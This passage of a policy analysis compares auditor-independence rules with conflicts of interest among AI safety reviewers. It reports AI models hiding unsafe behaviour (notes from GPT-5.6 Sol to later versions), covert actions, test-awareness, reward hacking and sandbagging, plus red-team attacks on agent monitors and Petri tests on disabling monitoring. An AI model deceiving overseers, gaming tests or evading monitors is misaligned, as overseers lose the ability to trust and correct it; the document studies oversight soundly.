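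Pre-approval is an effective safeguard only if the audit committee has good judgment. Enron's audit committee thought Andersen's help with complex transactions was an advantage, so it would presumably have approved the Raptor work.

The European Union's 2014 audit regulation bans auditors from selling certain services to the banks, insurers and listed companies they audit, and caps what they can earn from other non-audit services. Once an auditor has sold such a client permitted services for three years in a row, its fees for those services may not exceed 70 per cent of the average audit fee the client paid over the last three years.

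If Enron had paid $25 million every year for its audit, the cap would have been $17.5 million, well below the $27 million it spent on Andersen's consulting in 2000. But Andersen billed only about $7 million in total for its advice on the Raptors, LJM and Chewco, which the cap would have allowed. The cap reduces an auditor's financial interest in keeping a client happy but does little to stop auditors from reviewing their own work, which can happen even with a very small contract.

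This is a serious limitation for AI reviewers, because some of their advice is free. A METR researcher who spends a month improving a developer's safety plan without charge may become as attached to the plan as a paid consultant would.

### What the fee studies found

The SEC's *Final Rule* of 2000 required most public companies to disclose information about their auditor's non-audit services in their annual proxy statements. This gave researchers data on thousands of companies, and they soon disagreed about how to interpret it.

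Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, studied 3,074 companies that disclosed their auditors' fees in the first half of 2001. Companies where non-audit work made up a higher share of the fees were more likely to only just meet or beat analysts' forecasts, and they had larger discretionary accruals. Both are signs that managers might have adjusted earnings. Researchers estimate discretionary accruals by predicting a company's normal accruals from figures such as its sales growth and equipment, and treating the remainder as the managers' choice. Share prices also reacted slightly negatively to high non-audit fees on the day of disclosure.

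A year later Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew challenged this in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (2003). Using a similar sample, they found no significant link between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts. They also adjusted the accruals for company performance, since unusually profitable or unprofitable companies tend to have unusual accruals even when no one manipulates them. After this adjustment, the link with non-audit fees held only for accruals that lowered reported profit. Managers do sometimes hide profit in a good year to use in a bad one, but investors worry much more about auditors who let companies overstate profit.

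The non-audit share of a client's fees is a poor measure of how much the auditor depends on that client. The share was about 52 per cent for Enron, and it would be 67 per cent for a small company that paid its auditor $100,000 for the audit and $200,000 for advice. Andersen could less afford to lose Enron than a client of that size.

In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (2004), William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz used a more direct sign of bad accounts, the restatement, which is a company's public correction of accounts it has already issued. They used detailed fee data from large audit firms to compare companies that restated their accounts for 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that did not. They found no significant link between restatements and fees for designing financial systems or for internal audit, two services that Congress had just banned.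 Restatements were more common among companies that paid their auditor more for a miscellaneous group of other services, and less common among those that paid more for tax work.

None of these researchers could assign consulting at random, so companies chose for themselves whether to buy it. A company that is buying rivals and entering new markets needs more advice, and its accounts are also harder to get right. This would produce a link between consulting and bad accounts even if every auditor were incorruptible. Selection could also explain the tax result, if careful managers are more likely to pay for thorough tax work. Restatements are also a flawed measure because they count only errors that somebody found and corrected, so an auditor who successfully helps a client hide a misstatement will look good in the data.

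The tax result also fits the main argument for advisory work, that auditors learn about the client by doing it. Someone who has worked through a company's taxes knows which subsidiaries exist and where the odd transactions are, and may notice when the accounts leave something out.

Overall, I don't think the fee studies justify much confidence in either direction.

Studies of advisory fees are better evidence against the claim that consulting generally ruins audits than against a ban on auditing one's own work. You can tell very little from a company's total advisory fees about whether the auditor had to check its own advice. The case for the ban rests more on examples like the Raptors and on the difficulty of being objective about one's own work.

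A reviewer can also gain much of this knowledge without advising anyone. In March 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees attacked some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR then drew on those findings in its *Frontier Risk Report*. The employee learned how the monitoring worked by trying to defeat it, without having to design any of it.

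### The same services in AI

Several of the banned services have close counterparts in AI development:

| Banned service | AI counterpart | What the reviewer would later have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Management functions | Writing the developer's safety framework | Whether its own risk thresholds are strict enough |
| Financial information systems | Designing the monitoring of AI agents | Whether its own monitor misses bad behaviour |
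| Bookkeeping | Supplying training data or environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises) | Whether its own material taught the model something harmful |
| Financial software | Selling interpretability tools | Whether evidence from its own tool is reliable |
| Outsourced internal audit | Running the developer's internal evaluations | Whether its own tests were good enough |
| Valuations and actuarial services | Estimating a risk for the developer's safety report | Whether its own estimate is sound |

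Training data can create a conflict even when the reviewer publishes it for anyone to use. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes MALT, a published dataset of model behaviours that can undermine tests. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it to check how reliably monitors catch such behaviour. If a developer trained its monitor on MALT and METR then tested the monitor with similar examples, the monitor would look better than it is. METR could avoid this by keeping some examples private or writing new ones for each review.

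Goodfire's work at OpenAI involves both supplying tools and assessing models. Its researchers will use Goodfire's own platform to study models during training, and the main objective includes monitoring and debugging training runs, according to a description quoted by thezvi. Suppose the platform flags a strange pattern, Goodfire suggests a change to the training, and OpenAI makes it. Goodfire could report honestly on what it saw and did, but it would be a poor choice to certify that the finished model is safe, because it would be using its own platform to judge a change it had suggested.

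Running a developer's internal evaluations may become the most common conflict. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that developers set up an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. It would check the models, the systems around them and the company's decision-making. The team could be in-house, outsourced, or led by an employee with help from outside specialists. The paper treats outsourcing as a way to reduce worries about independence, and an outside team is less beholden to the managers it checks. But very few organisations, including the external reviewers, have the necessary skills, so each reviewer that joins a developer's internal audit reduces the number available to check that audit from outside.

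Anthropic may soon face this choice. Reuters reports that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, is one of Anthropic's evaluators, and that a planned partnership covers model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. If Anthropic cites Faculty's results in a risk report, Faculty should not review that part of the report.

METR separates its embedded team at Anthropic from its other staff, which protects secrets and may help a little with bias, but separating people within a reviewing organisation would not satisfy the accounting rule. Rule 2-01 treats an accounting firm as a single unit, including its departments, subsidiaries and associated entities. Andersen could not have complied with section 201 by using different staff to advise and audit the same client. According to Clubic, Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares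 in it and not to depend on it financially or operationally, but a reviewer could meet these conditions and still have written the policy it is assessing.

### METR and the safety policies

METR helped to invent the frontier safety policy, a document in which a developer sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protections it will have in place before a model reaches them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that METR introduced the concept in 2023, that the first such policy followed in September of that year, and that there are now twelve. In the autumn of 2025, METR was still helping companies develop their policies. In the same three months, it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, assessed a new OpenAI model before release, and published a summary of its advice on how OpenAI had tested another model for danger.

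Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its version of the idea METR had introduced. Still, METR did not judge its own work in any strong sense when it reviewed the report. It assessed whether Anthropic's evidence supported a conclusion about particular models, and it had not produced that evidence. It would have a real conflict if asked whether the Responsible Scaling Policy was good enough, and a worse one if it had commented privately on the policy's draft.

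METR's next reviews show how criticism can gradually become advice. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

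METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious faults in the survey. The most sceptical answer available was a chance below 50 per cent, which is far too vague to show that a risk is very low. Anthropic contacted five employees who had at first given other answers to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests and the model's months of public use.

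METR also recommended surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally, and offering an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". In November it published a review of the same section of Anthropic's August report. If Anthropic had rewritten its survey along these lines by then, METR was reviewing a survey that it had partly shaped.

This is still some way from Andersen's role in the Raptors. Financial auditors routinely tell clients which figures are wrong and then approve the corrected accounts, and an audit would be useless if they couldn't. Independence becomes a problem when the auditor supplies the replacement figures. Suggesting a single survey answer is close to that boundary, and writing the whole questionnaire would clearly cross it, much as SEC staff consider that supplying a template does.

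METR's way of publishing the February review is worth copying. Anthropic planned to correct its description of the survey in response to METR's comments, so METR wrote one review of the report as received and another that accounted for the expected changes. The second review drops two criticisms, one significant and one minor. METR (2026) published both and recommends the original review. Readers can therefore see what METR found before its comments improved the report, and won't mistake the corrected report for Anthropic's unaided work.

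Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the review, though it did not use the veto and requested no redactions. A review that the developer can suppress is hard to distinguish from private consulting. If Anthropic had blocked publication, it would have received two months of expert criticism, and the public would have learned nothing from it.

### Apollo Research and OpenAI

Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI to reduce the covert behaviour that it now looks for in OpenAI's models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists both its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a 2025 study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. In that study, the two organisations trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against covert behaviour before acting. Covert actions by o3 fell from about 13 per cent of test runs to 0.4 per cent. The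 trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which accounted for some of the improvement.

In the new pilot, six Apollo researchers will spend four months inside OpenAI assessing four claims. "Subversion" here means covertly working against the developer's intentions:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring it out.
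- Models have not attempted it during OpenAI's internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

UA.News reports in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* that OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began writing notes telling later versions of itself to hide mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo will receive data from OpenAI's reinforcement learning, including the rewards that models earned and, where available, their reasoning.

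If the models under assessment went through training derived from the 2025 study, Apollo will be judging its own work and will have a stake in finding that the training worked. If OpenAI used something else, the earlier project gives Apollo relevant knowledge and hardly any conflict. OpenAI could easily disclose which training it used. Joint studies that only measure behaviour are less of a problem, because Apollo can report a bad result without admitting that its own remedy failed.

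### Firms that help to design controls

Trump's accord with AI companies calls for outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a developer could therefore hire a firm to assess controls it had helped the developer design. Schellman sells AI assurance and stands to gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but the accord does leave this gap. Desai proposes modest remedies: assessors should disclose relevant commercial relationships before an assessment starts, document how they manage conflicts, and submit to independent quality review.

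Desai gives a hypothetical example and names no firm that has done this with a frontier developer. A close comparison is ordinary security assurance, where many firms sell a "readiness assessment" before a formal examination of a company's security controls, to identify what an examiner would find missing. A firm that reports that nobody reviews the access logs has identified a problem. If the firm also writes the log-review procedure, chooses the alerts and sets their thresholds, its later examination is a self-review, even if a different team carries it out.

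Disclosure alone would be a weak response to that conflict. A customer who learns that the examiner designed the alerts still cannot tell which weaknesses the examiner missed in both the design and the review.

### A narrower rule

Copying section 201 in full would exclude too many people. Much of the knowledge about detecting deception in AI models comes from a few groups that work closely with developers, and the field would learn more slowly if a joint study disqualified a group from every later review of that developer. A better rule would disqualify a group only from reviewing the matters it had worked on with the developer. The European Union's Digital Services Act takes a similar approach with the auditors of large online platforms.

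A rule could bar a reviewer from assessing any policy, safeguard, dataset, test or tool that it designed or supplied for a developer, for as long as the developer uses it. A fixed waiting period would suit this conflict poorly, because a badly designed monitor doesn't improve after a year. The ban would apply to the whole reviewing organisation and would include unpaid work.

Reviewers could still publish research, share methods with all developers on the same terms, and explain how a method works. They could also report faults and say what a repair must achieve, but not design the repair. For example, METR could tell OpenAI that its monitor misses a certain kind of attack and must catch 95 per cent of such attempts, but OpenAI's engineers would have to work out how.

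This distinction already matters at OpenAI. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. ITPro reports that METR's current work at OpenAI includes an assessment of monitoring. METR can test OpenAI's repairs without compromising its independence if OpenAI designed them.

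Publishing a method reduces the reviewer's conflict of interest, because outsiders can criticise the method and other reviewers can test it, which they can't do with private advice. Some conflict remains, because people tend to like their own published ideas too. OpenAI says it lets outside teams apply their own methods in independent evaluations, which is reasonable as long as someone other than the inventor occasionally checks whether the method works.

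Apollo's pilot is a useful test of the rule. A strict application of Section 201 might exclude Apollo altogether if the joint training study counted as a service to OpenAI. The narrower rule would let Apollo assess OpenAI's internal use of models, because it would be examining records of behaviour it did not produce. Apollo could also assess whether OpenAI can detect subversive reasoning, unless it had helped build the detector. On the second claim, Apollo could run its own tests, but it shouldn't be the only judge of whether those tests are strong.

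The training claim is harder, because the 2025 study is both published research and joint work with OpenAI on its models. Exempting all published research would let Apollo review the claim, which seems too generous. A better test would be whether the reviewer helped apply the method to the developer's systems. If OpenAI's current models use training that Apollo helped develop in this way, another reviewer should judge that training, and Apollo could explain the method to them. If OpenAI's staff later adapted the published method without Apollo's help, Apollo could take part in the review as long as it disclosed the connection and another reviewer checked its conclusion.

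A developer could abuse even this narrower rule. If it feared a particular reviewer, it could disqualify that reviewer by getting its private advice on the system due for review. Companies sometimes consult several law firms before a dispute to keep those firms from representing the other side. A reviewer can protect itself by declining such requests or by answering them publicly, so that the advice is available to every developer.

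## Rotating reviewers

An auditor that doesn't sell advice to a company can still grow too comfortable with it. After several years, the auditor may accept explanations that a newcomer would question, and objecting to a method it has repeatedly approved would mean admitting its earlier mistakes. Regulators try to limit this familiarity by requiring periodic changes of the partners who lead an audit (partner rotation) or of the whole audit firm (firm rotation). The United States requires only partner rotation, while the European Union requires both.

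### Time limits for partners and firms

In the United States, the lead partner on an audit may serve for five years in a row and must then stay off that audit for five. The same limits apply to the concurring partner, who checks the lead partner's work. Other audit partners may serve for seven years and must then stay off the audit for two.

The SEC's staff count a partner's years with a client across firms. If a lead partner changes firms after three years and the client follows, she can lead the audit for only two more years. She can't spend her five years off as the client's tax adviser, because time serving the client doesn't count as time away. A firm with fewer than five listed clients and fewer than ten partners is exempt from rotation if the PCAOB reviews each of those audits at least every three years.

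The European Union's 2014 regulation, which Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* reproduces, also limits firms, which may normally audit the same listed company, bank or insurer for no more than ten years. Member states may set a shorter limit. They may also allow up to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender after the first term, or up to 24 if it appoints a second firm to audit jointly. A regulator can add two years in exceptional cases. After that, neither the firm nor any other member of its network in the EU may audit the company for four years. A shorter break doesn't reset the count of years, according to guidance from CEAOB, the committee of European audit regulators.

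| Who rotates | Longest term | Time away |
|---|---|---|
| US lead and concurring partners | 5 years | 5 years |
| US other audit partners | 7 years | 2 years |
| EU key audit partners | 7 years | 3 years |
| EU audit firms | 10 years, extendable to 20 or 24 | 4 years |

The American five-year limit would not have changed much at Enron, because David Duncan had led Andersen's work there since 1997 and could still have finished the 2001 audit. Andersen had been Enron's auditor since the company's creation in 1985, so a ten-year limit on firms would have removed it several years before the Raptors, though nobody can know whether its successor would have refused them.

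### Why the United States never required firm rotation

In 2002, Congress considered requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but witnesses disagreed about the idea. In Section 207 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Congress instead ordered a study from its audit agency, the GAO. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) estimated that Fortune 1000 companies had kept the same auditor for 22 years on average, and that about a tenth had kept theirs for more than 50 years.

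The GAO surveyed accounting firms that each audited at least ten public companies, along with finance chiefs and audit committee chairs at large companies. About 79 per cent of the firms and companies thought changing auditors made an audit failure more likely in the new auditor's early years. Nearly all the firms expected a first-year audit to cost over 20 per cent more than later audits. And 59 per cent of the firms said they would probably move their most experienced staff to other clients as a term neared its end. The respondents had reasons to oppose rotation, since the firms would lose clients and the companies would have to train new auditors. But most of the investors, regulators and consumer advocates the GAO interviewed held similar views.

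The GAO roughly estimated that changing firms could cost a company an extra 43 to 128 per cent of its usual yearly audit fee. Large companies spent only about 0.04 per cent of their operating expenses on audits, so a company with $10 billion of expenses would normally pay $4 million, and a change would add at most about $5 million. The bigger obstacle was a lack of alternatives. Many large companies would consider only the four biggest firms, and the need for industry expertise and the new independence rules might leave them just one or two real choices. The GAO advised regulators to see first how well partner rotation and the other reforms worked.

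The PCAOB returned to the idea of term limits for auditors in August 2011 with a concept release, a document regulators use to gather comments before proposing a rule. Its chairman, James Doty, argued that term limits might reduce the pressure on auditors to protect long client relationships at investors' expense (PCAOB (2011)). The PCAOB asked whether a limit should apply only to relationships of more than ten years, or only to the largest audits.

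Representative Robert Hurt said that more than 90 per cent of the 700-odd comments opposed firm rotation (*Audit Integrity and Job Protection Act*, Congressional Record, 2013). He and Gregory Meeks sponsored a bill to stop the PCAOB from ever requiring it. Meeks argued that many companies had "none or, at best, one or two credible options". Maxine Waters supported the bill but disliked restricting a regulator for raising an unpopular idea, and she added a requirement that the GAO update its study.

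The House passed the bill by 321 votes to 62 in July 2013, the Journal of Accountancy reported. It never became law, but the PCAOB stopped pursuing term limits anyway. In February 2014 Doty told the SEC that the Board had no active project on them, according to NYSSCPA's *PCAOB chair says board won't push on audit rotation*.

### What happens when partners and firms change

In theory, a fixed end date should make an audit firm more honest. In the earlier example, an auditor with five more years of income from a client expected to lose $3.8 million by reporting a misstatement and $3 million by keeping quiet. With three years left, the client's business is worth about $5 million to the auditor, so the expected cost of reporting falls to $2.5 million and reporting becomes the cheaper choice. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, use similar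 reasoning to predict stricter audits in the last of the three terms that an Italian auditor may serve. The outgoing firm also knows that a rival will soon examine the same accounts, which makes a cover-up more likely to be discovered.

Partner rotation mostly addresses the personal relationship, and it has a weaker effect on these incentives because the firm keeps the client. The best evidence on it comes from confidential PCAOB records. Gipper, Hail and Leuz used them in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), later published in *The Accounting Review*, to follow 3,333 clients of six large American audit firms from 2008 to 2014. The study covered 17,903 yearly audits and 3,852 changes of partner, about 62 per cent of them at the five-year limit.

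If familiarity harms audits, they should get worse during a partner's term and improve when a new partner arrives. Gipper and colleagues compared each client with itself over time on measures such as restatements, unusual accruals, warnings about weak controls and failings that PCAOB inspectors found. Almost none of these measures had a clear link to how long the partner had served. The accruals test could have detected a yearly change of less than 0.1 per cent of a company's assets.

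The exception was that companies announced more restatements in the first two years after a change of partner, which suggests that new partners find old errors. But new misstatements were no rarer in those two years, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020). The same article describes a smaller study of 171 partner changes, which found no improvement afterwards and weak evidence of more misstatements.

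American law made every lead partner leave after five years, so these studies can't show what a partner would do in year twelve. The results could mean that familiarity is harmless, or that five years is short enough to prevent the harm. The studies do show that partner rotation is fairly cheap. A new partner spends more hours on the audit at first, and at large clients seems to shadow the old one before taking over.

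Firm rotation is more disruptive. Italy has required it since 1975, and *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Francis, Marra and Pettinicchio, 2015) examines its effects on fees, hours and earnings quality. Incoming firms charged 16 per cent less than normal in the first year, although they worked 17 per cent more hours, and later more than recovered the discount. Outgoing firms charged 7 per cent extra in their final year. They did not cut their effort, although American firms had told the GAO to expect this. But the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. An Italian auditor could stay with a client for at most nine years, so this weaker period made up at least a third of its tenure.

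The European reform offers some evidence that a new audit firm looks at a company differently. European auditors must list the matters that needed most of their attention, such as an uncertain valuation. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?*, compared these lists from year to year, using 6,103 company-year observations from 29 countries between 2018 and 2022. The topics changed considerably when a new firm took over, but only slightly when a new partner did. A new partner usually inherits the firm's methods and much of the old team. A different list shows that the new auditor focused on different matters, but not that it found more. Federsel also cites an Italian study by Horton and colleagues in which only partner rotation improved audit quality.

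Many Dutch companies changed audit firms early because they expected a national rule that never took effect. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies* (de Jong, Hijink and in 't Veld, 2020) found that errors were more likely in a new firm's first-year audit, but its survey also found broad support for firm rotation, including among auditors.

A new audit firm therefore seems to raise new questions, but it makes more mistakes while it learns about the client. Partner rotation has few drawbacks, but it probably does little beyond preventing very long relationships.

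### How quickly AI reviewers become familiar

A limit in years suits companies that publish one set of accounts a year. Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026. At that pace, a reviewer who stayed for five years would judge ten reports, covering many generations of models. Brundage and colleagues want reviews after major releases and serious incidents as well as at regular intervals, which would raise the number further.

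Embedded reviewers also accumulate time with a developer much faster than audit partners do with a client. The median lead partner in the PCAOB data spent 293 hours a year on a client, or about 1,465 hours over a five-year term. A reviewer who works inside a developer for 40 hours a week passes that total in 37 weeks. If Apollo Research's staff work full time during their four months at OpenAI, each will spend almost 700 hours there, more than the median lead partner spends on a client in two years. Hours are a crude measure of closeness, since people spend many hours alone with documents. But a five-year limit would allow an embedded reviewer far more contact than it allows an audit partner.

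Some of the knowledge lost through rotation goes out of date quickly in AI. Knowing how a retired model behaved may not help much with its successor. Knowledge of the organisation, such as what it normally records and how it described the same safeguard last year, stays useful for longer. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack received fuller transcripts from OpenAI only after they pointed out gaps. A reviewer who doesn't know what a developer usually keeps is more likely to miss such gaps.

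A new reviewer has no earlier advice to defend. METR suggested changes to Anthropic's staff survey when it reviewed the February report, then reviewed the same section of the August report. A different reviewer could have assessed any new survey without judging its own advice.

### Changing people, changing organisations or adding a second reviewer

Rotating individuals is the easiest of these to arrange. An embedded team of six could replace two members every six months, so each person would serve 18 months and four people would always know the developer well. European audit firms already have to rotate their senior staff gradually. If each person must then spend 18 months away from that developer, the reviewing organization needs twelve suitable people to keep six in place, and a small specialist might not have that many.

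An overlap between old and new members would preserve knowledge, but it would also pass on the old members' assumptions. To counter this, newcomers could write their own list of the main risks before reading their predecessors' files. METR as an organisation would still need Anthropic's goodwill, whichever six people it sent.

Replacing the organisation removes more of that dependence, and would probably change an AI review more than replacing the audit firm changes an audit. Large audit firms follow the same standards, whereas METR, Apollo Research and Transluce look for different problems with different methods. But results from successive reviewers would be hard to compare. If another group took over METR's estimates of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, readers might not be able to tell whether a different estimate came from a change in pace or from the new group's methods.

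The new reviewer could solve this by repeating some of its predecessor's tests once alongside its own, but it would need the old tests and data. De Jong and colleagues explain that European law requires an outgoing auditor to prepare a hand-over file for the next one. An AI reviewer's confidentiality agreement may forbid sharing such a file. The developer would have to consent before the first review began, when neither side knew what the file would contain.

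The developer should not control the timing either. Enron had Carl Bass removed from his role when he became inconvenient, and a developer could present a similar removal as routine rotation. In the PCAOB data, Gipper and colleagues found more restatements and inspection failings just before partners left early without a stated reason such as retirement. They suggest that firms were replacing partners who had done poor audits. An outsider who sees only the departure can't tell whether the partner was removed for poor work or for being too strict. A developer should therefore have to announce any early change of reviewer and let the reviewer comment on the reason.

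Adding a second reviewer could bring some fresh scrutiny while keeping the first one's knowledge. The European rules treat this as a partial substitute for rotation, since a company that adds a joint auditor can keep its old firm for up to 24 years. For AI, a second team might repeat the most important parts of a quarter of all assessments, chosen at random after the first team has finished. Over ten half-yearly reports, there is a 94 per cent chance that the second team would check at least one. If the only rule were a five-year limit on reviewing organisations, no new reviewer would arrive until after the tenth report.

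The first team would also have a reason to be careful with every report, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did once engineers began repeating their measurements. OpenAI's four embedded reviewers don't provide this check because each has a different task. Finding a second team would be difficult, and the developer would have to give it nearly the same access as the first.

### How many reviewers rotation needs

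Firm rotation works only if enough eligible reviewers exist. Suppose a developer has one reviewer at a time, and each reviewer serves for *T* years and must then stay away for *C* years. Other reviewers, each serving *T* years, must cover that absence, so the developer needs at least 1 + *C*/*T* reviewers in total, with *C*/*T* rounded up to a whole number.

| Term (*T*) | Time away (*C*) | *C*/*T*, rounded up | Reviewers needed |
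|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4 years | 1 | 2 |
| 5 years | 4 years | 1 | 2 |
| 2 years | 4 years | 2 | 3 |
| 1 year | 4 years | 4 | 5 |

Two firms can meet the European rotation periods by taking turns, so a company with only one alternative to its present auditor could comply. But Meeks warned that the only other qualified firm might charge an excessive fee.

Two-year terms would suit the speed of AI development better, but if reviewers must stay away for four years between terms, each developer needs three of them. Suppose five reviewers exist, and two can't review a particular developer because they own its shares or designed its safeguards. The other three are just enough. If one of them closes or refuses the developer's contract terms, the developer will have no eligible reviewer for two years in every six. Cutting the time away to two years would let the remaining two alternate, though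 each would then review the same developer half the time.

The calculation applies separately to each kind of work. If only two of the five reviewers can test whether a model schemes, those tests can't follow the two-year rotation, even if neither reviewer has a conflict of interest.

Four developers on the two-year scheme need only four reviewers rather than twelve, assuming each reviewer can handle one developer at a time. The reviewers rotate among the developers, and each returns to its first developer after six years away. However, a team that had just spent two years inside OpenAI would move straight to a competitor, and a single conflict of interest could disrupt the rotation.

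Two-year terms for whole organisations look too ambitious with so few reviewers available. Developers and reviewers could start by replacing individuals every 18 months and having a second team repeat some assessments. They could also limit each reviewing organisation to five years, followed by four years away. This needs only two eligible reviewers, which would leave one spare in the example above. A reviewer could stay longer if a second one joined it and both signed the report, as under the European rule on joint audits.

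## AI models that do part of the review

Reviewers now use AI models for much of the work a junior auditor would do, from inventing test scenarios to grading the results. Replacing a reviewer, or adding a second one, brings less fresh scrutiny if both reviewers use the same model to read the evidence.

### From test scenario to finding

Petri, an open-source tool released in October 2025, automates most of an assessment (Anthropic, *Petri*, 2025). A person starts the process by writing a short instruction in plain language. One example tests whether a model will switch off monitoring. The tool poses as a hospital administrator and asks the model to review a patient's case. The files include a memo revealing that administrators will shut down any system that favours expensive treatments, and a settings file that the model could use to switch off the monitoring.

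An "auditor" model then writes the administrator's messages, makes up the files and tools, and holds the conversation with the model under test. If that model refuses, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A "judge" model reads the transcript, copies out the key passages, writes a summary and scores the behaviour on 36 scales, such as deceiving the user. People then sort the transcripts by score and read the most interesting ones. Anthropic published example transcripts with summaries that a judge model had drafted and Anthropic staff had lightly edited.

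In Anthropic's first large trial, five models from three developers each served as both auditor and judge. Each tested 14 models in 111 scenarios, and all five judged every transcript, so each tested model received 2,775 scores. As an auditor, Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved as if it were the model under test about a tenth of the time. The auditors' simulated users used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real people do, which could help a model detect that it is being tested.

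Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute used an early version when it tested Sonnet 4.5, so a government reviewer examined Anthropic's model partly with Anthropic's tool. This is less worrying because anyone can inspect and change Petri's code, but Anthropic had tuned the judge's instructions for one of its own models, Claude Opus 4.1. Petri has since become a collaboration between the Institute's red team and the group behind Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, which should reduce Anthropic's influence over it.

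In November 2025, METR gave a model a narrower job while assessing OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on a set of software tasks. A monitor built on OpenAI's GPT-5 read 385 attempts, looking for reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating. It flagged 27, and METR's staff checked these by hand and confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as failures cut METR's main estimate of the coding model's ability, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

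The same monitor checked 51 transcripts that included the model's reasoning for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It flagged seven, all of them false alarms. METR had also used AI to read GPT-5's reasoning a few months earlier. METR reported that this helped show that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging and uncovered many cases of cheating, but its summary doesn't name the model that did the reading.

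| Step | Petri trial | METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | People write 111 instructions | METR uses its own task collections |
| Running the test | Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or o4-mini plays the user and the tools | METR's software gives the model tools and a budget |
| Reading transcripts | The same five models | A monitor built on GPT-5 |
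| Grading | The same five models | Task scores, which people overrule if they confirm cheating |
| Checking the reader | People read transcripts selected by score | People check every flagged attempt |

### Why the reviewing model's maker matters

In METR's assessment, one OpenAI model produced the evidence and another read it. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance, which it had not verified, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. Even if METR had paid list price for every token, it would still have used OpenAI's work to check OpenAI's work. This resembles self-review, except that the work being checked was the developer's rather than the reviewer's own advice.

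Two models from one developer are likely to share much of their training data and many of their training methods. If those methods led both models to treat a certain kind of misleading answer as acceptable, the reviewing model would not flag such an answer in a transcript. An auditor model with the same flaw might never generate a scenario that tests for it.

The developer can also change the reviewing model. A reviewer that measures in March how often a hosted model misses flaws may be using a different version in June. In principle, a developer could train the model to overlook particular behaviour, though nothing suggests that any developer has done this.

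The problem would be worse if the reviewer could not see the original evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share with auditors. This could give reviewers information from files they would otherwise never see. But if the developer's own model writes the summary, the reviewer cannot tell what it left out unless someone first tests the model on documents whose contents the reviewer knows.

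Human auditors who check their own work have their pride and their fees to protect. A model has no fees to lose, so the practical concerns are that it may judge related models too kindly or make the same mistakes as they do, and researchers have measured both.

### Do models favour their own work?

In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could recognise its own summaries of news articles, and linked this ability to a preference for its own text. Early tests for this preference had trouble separating favouritism from good judgement. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that if a model's answers are always better than a weaker model's, it is right to prefer them every time.

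A model acting as a judge can look strongly biased toward its own family when that family's answers are simply better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) by having them choose between answers written by those families. No model judged its own text. The obvious measure of bias compares, for example, a Qwen judge's support for Qwen answers with its support for other families' answers. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi hardly biased, but the measure mostly tracked which family wrote better answers, with a correlation of 0.95.

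Awuni and colleagues then compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. On average, a judge gave its own family 6.7 percentage points more support than the other judges did. Qwen and Yi were equally biased, at 7.6 points each. Familiarity may be part of the cause, since their own family's text was easier for the judges to predict. Allowing for this shrank the effect by 61 per cent.

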